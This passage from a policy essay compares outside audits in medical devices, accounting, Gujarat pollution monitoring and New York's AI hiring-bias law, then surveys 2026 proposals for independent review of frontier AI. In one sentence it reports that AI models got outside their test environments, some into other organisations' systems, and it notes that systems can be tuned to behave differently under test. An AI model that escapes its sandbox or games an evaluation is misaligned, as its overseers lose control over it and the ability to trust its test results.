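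French courts were harder on the certifier. In 2018, France's highest civil court pointed out that PIP had bought far too little approved gel in 2004 for the number of implants it sold, which anyone comparing the two figures could have noticed. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland argued throughout that PIP had deceived it too. That is true, but a certifier is of little use if it can't detect problems the manufacturer hides.

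In 2017 the EU adopted a stricter regulation, which replaced the old rules from 2021. Notified bodies must now audit each manufacturer every year, and at least once every five years they must visit unannounced and test samples. A lead auditor may not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals, so it cannot secretly look for a more lenient body. It must also have enough insurance or money to compensate people it harms.

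National authorities now assess the notified bodies that certify medical devices together with experts from other countries and the European Commission before designating them. This removed weak certifiers but left too few to do the work. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation and received 1,990 certificates. Paediatric cardiologists warned that hospitals could lose specialised catheters for newborn babies, because too few are sold to justify the cost of a new certificate. In 2023 the EU gave existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, to meet the new requirements.

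In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the system. Among other changes, certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years, and notified bodies would carry out periodic reviews instead. The shortage of certifiers is a good reason to cut repetitive paperwork, but not to weaken unannounced visits and sample tests, which were the checks most likely to have caught PIP.

### Accounting: inspecting the auditors

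Every listed American company must hire an outside accounting firm to audit its annual accounts. Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. An Andersen partner who challenged the accounts would have risked both payments. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, collapsed the following year.

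Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and it moved the power to hire and pay the auditor from the company's managers to a committee of independent directors. After five years, the accounting firm must replace the partner who leads the audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers auditors, inspects their work and can fine or expel them.

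According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones once every three years. Its inspectors review the auditor's files for a sample of audits, mostly ones they consider risky. In the most serious category of deficiency, the auditor did not have enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) found such deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed, but points out that they do not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong.

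The PCAOB does not name the companies whose audits were deficient. It also keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's internal quality controls secret for a year and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. The PCAOB (2026) published its criticisms of one firm in March. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to improve, but investors may spend that year relying on an auditor that the inspectors consider badly run.

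There is some evidence that inspection works. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect some of these auditors but not others, because some governments, including China's, did not let it in. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls.

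Inspection results for the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have changed a lot in a few years. Thomson Reuters gives the figures up to 2024, and *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest one.

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

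Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At EY, the number fell from 18 of 64 audits in 2024 to three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the latest improvement in the Big Four's inspection results at 1 in 14,000. Either the audits improved, or the inspectors changed their methods or became more lenient. The published rates aren't enough to tell which, because they depend on the inspectors as much as on the auditors.

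The PCAOB has come under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the securities regulator, but the Senate dropped the idea. The PCAOB's chair left that July. It had concluded 28 enforcement cases against auditors that year before she left, and it concluded five under her temporary successor, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). A permanent chairman took over in February 2026. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, calls the PCAOB "defanged" and reports that its budget has shrunk.

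However, the inspectors still found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). This is slight evidence that they haven't simply become lenient, but those audits come under a separate inspection programme.

Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, so that it could improve the files first. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. PIP had received advance warning legally, because TÜV Rheinland announced its visits.

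### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and Congress refused. Since 2016, the EU has required listed companies to do so, normally at least every ten years. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an Indian state (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

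From 1996, many polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, while plants paid about 24,000 on average (roughly $480 at the time), so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

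The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
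3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

To calculate accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how much they normally vary. They averaged the results separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged those two figures. Zero meant a perfect match, and a positive score meant the auditor had reported more pollution than the engineers found. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

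Near the end of the second year, the same engineers also repeated measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The results were clearest for dust from boiler chimneys, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but in the repeat measurements 59% exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

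| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between the share of readings that auditors reported as compliant and the share that were compliant when repeated, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, though the dust figures show that some auditors still invented readings. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

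Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

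How the regulator enforced the limits explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so they carried on as before.

Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each part of the package contributed, because they introduced most of it at once. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could take a higher fee and still report what the plant wanted. By their tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They also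 warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if the engineers who repeated the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. It had also approved repeat checks but had not begun them on site by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason, and 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have been the obstacle. Without those checks, auditors have much less reason to fear being caught reporting a false reading, so the statewide scheme may work less well than the experiment did.

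India's national government has since written random assignment into its Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules bar auditors from checking companies in which they have a financial interest or projects whose impact assessments they prepared. They leave the fees to later guidelines. One clause also refers to audits that the company assigns, so it isn't clear that random assignment will cover every audit. Two law students add, in Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, that nobody has to publish the audits and that a government official's report overrides an auditor's if they conflict.

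### What carries over to fairness

An auditor's conflict of interest is probably more dangerous in fairness audits than in pollution audits, because it can affect the choice of test as well as the result. A Gujarat auditor who wanted to please a plant had to make up a pollution reading. An auditor of the retailer's CV-screening software could please the retailer without lying, by choosing equalised odds over selection rates, merging small groups or testing at a lenient cut-off, and anyone who repeated the test would get the same favourable figure.

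This makes random assignment and pay from a common fund more attractive. One drawback is that a new auditor needs time to understand a hiring system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as accounting, where auditors must first learn a client's books, and longer assignments make sense here for the same reason. An in-house team can still do most of the testing, as Boeing's does, if outsiders regularly repeat part of it and its members can report problems without risking their pay.

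An auditor of an AI system also needs access to the company's internal records and test results. The most important evidence was in PIP's purchase records, which the certifier did not examine, and Boeing's simulator results, which the regulator did not receive. An auditor of the CV software would need the scores, the applicants' groups and the source of the "qualified" label, as well as any unfavourable tests that the developer ran and set aside. Guidehouse receives only totals from Meta, so it could not spot a problem in the underlying records, just as TÜV Rheinland could not from its announced visits.

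Software is easier to retest than a chimney's emissions, because an outsider can run the same version on the same CVs and should get nearly identical scores, whereas pollution changes from day to day. But the outsider has to test the version that customers use. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect a laboratory test and reduce their emissions only while it lasted, which American regulators exposed in 2015. A developer could similarly give the auditor a specially prepared model, so surprise checks on live systems would be worth the effort.

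Finally, someone has to be able to act on the findings. The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution only where they expected a penalty, and PIP's implants stayed on the market until government inspectors acted. The Dutch equality body found that Facebook's job adverts discriminated, but its decision was not binding. Data protection authorities can ban processing, so an accurate audit would help applicants more if it went to one of them automatically.

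### Where the comparison breaks down

Honest engineers with good equipment would broadly agree on whether a chimney emits more than 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. In the earlier example of the retailer's software, honest auditors would also agree that it selected 45% of group A and 24% of group B, and 80% of the qualified people in each. But they could still disagree about whether the software was fair, and repeating the measurements would not settle the disagreement.

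The criteria in the other industries also involve value judgements. FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, which reflects a view about how much safety is worth paying for. Accountants argue about the value of a patent. But in these cases a public authority or a recognised board makes the main choices before the tester arrives. EU law does not settle the equivalent choices about the gap between groups in hiring.

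A notified body that decides whether an implant's benefits outweigh its risks comes closer to certifying a value judgement, but the patient who takes the risk is usually also the one who hopes to benefit. Airline passengers' interests don't conflict either, since they all want the plane to land safely. But if the retailer can interview only a fixed number of people, every extra place for group B means one fewer for group A.

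Mistakes in these fields are also easier to notice than mistakes in AI fairness. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the rules, but two crashes showed that compliance wasn't enough. When implants rupture or companies go bankrupt, people re-examine the criteria as well as the products. A hiring tool can wrongly reject thousands of people without causing any such event, so a bad fairness criterion could stay in use for years.

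Lawmakers could regulate fairness as they regulate pollution, by setting a numerical limit such as the four-fifths ratio. Auditors would then have a definite figure to measure, and a company could no longer choose whichever measure suited it. But if companies still chose their auditors, many reported ratios would probably fall just above the limit, at 0.81 or 0.82, as dust readings in Gujarat clustered just below theirs. A regulator could at least look for that pattern. A fixed ratio would also miss unfairness that affects everyone equally, such as the ride-hailing app's battery surcharge.

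Without an agreed number, an auditor who certified the CV software as "fair" would be deciding how to trade one group's interests against another's, with no public authority to do so. In accounting, an American auditor's opinion states that the accounts "present fairly" the company's finances under named accounting rules, but it doesn't cover how the company treats its customers. A fairness auditor could issue a similarly limited certificate, confirming that the retailer's figures are correct, that they cover the groups and cut-off the retailer describes, and that the retailer chose its measure before seeing the results. If the retailer had chosen equalised odds and accepted a selection-rate ratio of 0.53, the auditor would report both facts, and a regulator or court would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

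## What happened where outside bias audits of AI became compulsory

In 2023, New York City became the first place to require outside bias audits of commercial hiring software. The EU now requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and these audits cover discrimination among many other subjects.

### What New York's law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. The job must normally be linked to an office in the city. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines this phrase narrowly to mean that employers rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to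 overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose the retailer opened a New York office. If its recruiters never looked below the top fifth of the ranking, they would be rejecting four applicants in five on the score alone, and the law would apply. If they read every CV and gave the score the same weight as work experience, the same software would probably fall outside the law.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them, and the employer or vendor pays the fee.

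The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, just below the four-fifths threshold. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but not for age or disability. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

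If the software gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can mislead an employer like the retailer, whose recruiters read only the top fifth of CVs, because the same scores can produce an acceptable ratio at the median and a much lower one at a stricter cut-off.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

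The law sets no minimum impact ratio. In the city's sample audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Discrimination law still applies, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles those claims. The fine for using a tool without an audit or the required notices is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation.

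### What employers published

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). After checking what the students found and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

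Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, because of the law.

Those 23 employers may have been right, but an outsider can't check. An employer that has posted nothing may not use hiring software, may have decided that the software's score counts for too little for the law to apply, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it would rather not publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether it is breaking the law by posting nothing. The share of covered employers in the sample that had published an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that posted audits did.

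Publication could be ambiguous too. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer that its software wasn't covered.

Employers also have a financial reason to interpret the law narrowly. A year of daily fines at the maximum rate comes to $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. A published impact ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors said many tools on the market fall below that level, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began searching. This pattern is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but doesn't prove that they did.

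The AI Act avoids part of this problem because a developer that considers its recruitment software exempt has to say so in a public database.

### What the audits were worth

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Wright and colleagues, who counted individual ratios, because one audit can contain more than twenty.

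Auditors had trouble even with the simple formula. The city's rule compares every group with the most selected one, so an impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits included a ratio that did. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group.

Missing data was a bigger problem. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city forbids auditors to guess it. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was available for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

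selected / (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

Suppose the software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If it selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.08.

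On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that some employers and vendors presented as proof of fairness.

An auditor may use test data if there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did. The city requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. In some audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results were unrelated to how the software treats people.

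Auditors can also pool data from several employers and from different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the result if it contributed any of its own records. Readers of an audit on one company's website often couldn't tell how much of the data came from that company. Pooling can hide bias. If the software selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs, the impact ratio is 0.67 for each kind of job but 1 for both together. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that a Stanford study found tools that could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

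The employer's settings also matter because two companies can use the same software with different cut-offs. In the preamble to its July 2026 regulation, the European Union cited bias arising from deployers' actions as a reason to let them process sensitive data for bias tests.

People who sell audits have complained about the method too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for an audit firm that built software to help employers comply with the law. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), discusses difficulties including the reliability of the data, the groups the law covers and the impact ratio itself. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared whether tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

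### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department mostly waited for complaints, although rejected applicants would rarely know that an employer had skipped an audit. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

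The department had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for its review or consulted the city's technology office. It could have found some of the problems with little expertise. In 86% of audits, for example, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

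The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff and that it has a new data analysis division. The law firm expects closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but it gives equal prominence to the department's campaigns on pricing and subscriptions.

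More staff will help only if the department starts questioning employers that have published nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) concludes that the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. New York City has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

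The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, YouTube and X. Under Article 37, each of these companies must hire and pay an independent auditor once a year to check whether it complies. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and its premises, and answer the auditor's questions.

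The European Commission names the platforms that must be audited, so a platform can't decide for itself that the rule doesn't apply. Anyone can also see when a report is missing. Temu's and XNXX.com's were missing when the others came out in late 2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

Auditors give one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. In the first round, in 2024, 18 of the 19 reports contained negative conclusions; Wikipedia's did not. In 2025, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. A third round is due around the end of 2026.

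The overall opinions make compliance look worse than it was. KPMG (2026) found that negative opinions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These figures must refer to individual obligations, since nearly every platform failed overall. KPMG sells audits, so it has an interest in showing that they help. A platform can also improve its results by hiring a more lenient auditor.

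DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) suggests that something like this may have happened at X. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than others in the industry and faulted X on points the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO. Replacing a critical auditor is a worrying sign, though changing auditors is legal and rotation can be healthy. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, after an investigation it had opened about a year before FTI's report appeared.

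The DSA, unlike New York's law, has a follow-up procedure. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes and a timetable, as Google explains in its response to its second audit. The platform must then report what it has done or justify not following the recommendations.

The audits address discrimination less directly. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The auditor then examines whether the platform did this properly, so the platform makes the first judgement of fairness. The DSA doesn't specify a fairness measure or an acceptable gap. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that the first reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves.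 An auditor who used such a benchmark for discrimination would be checking whether the platform had met its own standard.

There is little research on how DSA auditors test algorithms, and the criticism so far concerns systemic risks in general, so it is hard to say how thoroughly the auditors check for discrimination. Facebook has been subject to these audits since the first round, but the evidence behind the Dutch and French rulings on its job adverts came from Global Witness, which had only an advertising account.

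The DSA also gives a role to outsiders other than auditors, through transparency tools that Zornetta (2026) discusses alongside the audits. Under Article 40, for example, approved researchers can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. A researcher whom the platform neither chose nor paid could use this data to examine who sees job adverts.

### What an auditor can establish with different kinds of access

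Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules don't settle how an auditor should get access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. According to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings.

An auditor with only query access to the retailer's CV software could submit CVs and see their scores. By submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, the auditor could prove that the software treats equal applicants differently, but proving that it doesn't is much harder. If the name never changed the outcome in 1,000 random pairs, it could still do so in up to about 0.3% of similar cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be 60 of the retailer's 20,000 applicants a year. The auditor also couldn't calculate the retailer's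 impact ratio, because that depends on who actually applies.

With the retailer's records of applicants' scores, their groups and the recruiters' decisions, the auditor could calculate selection rates for each kind of job at the cut-off the retailer uses. The auditor could also learn from the developer's documentation that the software rewards punctuality, which might otherwise take a very large number of queries to discover. But someone has to check that the records are complete, for instance by comparing a random sample with the original applications.

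An auditor with access to the model itself can investigate causes. The auditor could look for internal patterns that correspond to sex or race and switch them off, as Karvonen and Marks did with open-weight models. An auditor who also had the training data could retrain the software without a suspicious input and see whether it still predicted performance equally well. This would help in an indirect discrimination case, where the employer has to show that it could not have used a less harmful tool. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need this kind of access and documentation, because queries alone can miss faults and rarely explain them.

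Even an auditor with full access to the model needs the hiring records. Without applicants' data, the auditor couldn't calculate real selection rates or know whether recruiters follow the scores. Whatever the level of access, a company can make the system the auditor examines look fairer than the one it deploys.

Companies reasonably object that giving auditors full access could expose trade secrets and applicants' private information. An auditor can avoid most of that risk by working on the company's own computers. Cost may be a better objection for small employers. It would make sense for the vendor to pay for one thorough examination of the model and for each employer to supply its own selection rates.

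### Whether the idea is at fault

New York's experience is weak evidence against outside bias audits, because the city let employers decide whether the law covered them, accepted audits based on invented scores and barely checked the results. Wright and colleagues think researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

The Comptroller's review was itself external, so its results are evidence for external review. Its staff had the same published audits as the department and found many more possible violations. The DSA audits also show that auditors can report negative findings about the companies that pay them, at least when an obligation is specific enough to check. Neither result shows that auditors would be equally firm about discrimination, where companies can more easily dispute a finding.

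Unlike Europe's impact assessments, New York's law has also produced results that anyone can examine. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores and missing data only because employers had to publish their audits.

Most of the failures therefore came from problems with scope, access and enforcement, which lawmakers could fix. But neither law sets an acceptable gap between groups, so a regulator or a court would still have to decide that even if the audits were much better.

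## How current proposals for outside review of AI would work

Outside review of AI gained powerful supporters in 2026, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had got outside their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computer systems. Most of the plans that followed apply to frontier models and aim to prevent cyberattacks, new weapons and a loss of human control. The model in the retailer's CV-screening software could pass these reviews without anyone checking how it treats applicants.

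### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
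2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors.

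Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the outside assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and still keep its promise. The gap is real, even though Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from strict standards.

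The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking as areas for the internal controls, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). These are examples, so a company could add controls for discrimination, but it doesn't have to. If it doesn't, there are none for the auditor to check.

### State laws and federal bills

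Illinois now requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The audit supports the law's main requirement, that developers publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

California has passed two laws that depend on each other. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for "independent verification organisations", which would check AI developers' compliance. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The sponsors agreed to coordinate the two only in June 2026, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

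The original version of SB 813 would have let companies volunteer for certification by outside panels in return for legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Depending on the kind of protection, an applicant rejected by a certified AI system could have been worse off than with no review, because the company could have used the certificate against her in court.

Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors. In late November, California's governor asked for action within 30 days on further bills that would require outside oversight of large developers and let the state shut down systems in an emergency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

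Three bills in Congress would go further than the state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would leave to developers:

- The FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators inside AI companies but sets no binding safety standards. As its sponsors introduced it in July, it also required model cards and incident reports, with duties that grew with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
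- The MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions.

IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that an earlier bipartisan draft built on the Illinois audit requirement. A federal centre would have licensed the auditors, and developers would have paid $1 million for each violation. Some in the industry objected that the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make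 it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The European and British plans

The EU's Code of Practice already requires outside evaluators for some frontier models, and the AI Office is developing criteria for who should qualify. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. This would fill the gap that Desai found in the accord, but the scores would apply only to evaluators of systemic risks. The AI Office may still change the criteria.

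The UK has tried to build up an AI assurance industry instead of requiring reviews. AI assurance services check and demonstrate whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the British market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap's proposals for addressing the shortage of skills and uneven quality include a voluntary code of ethics for the profession. The roadmap dates from the Starmer government, which has since left office.

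| Design | Who selects and pays the reviewer | Access | Publication | Power to block a release | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | The developer | No rule | No rule | None | No requirement |
| Illinois law | The developer | Rules in the law | Rules in the law | None from the audit itself | No, the law targets catastrophic risk |
| California laws | The client, from a state register | Depends on future standards | Depends on future standards | None | Possible, because the register covers AI audits generally |
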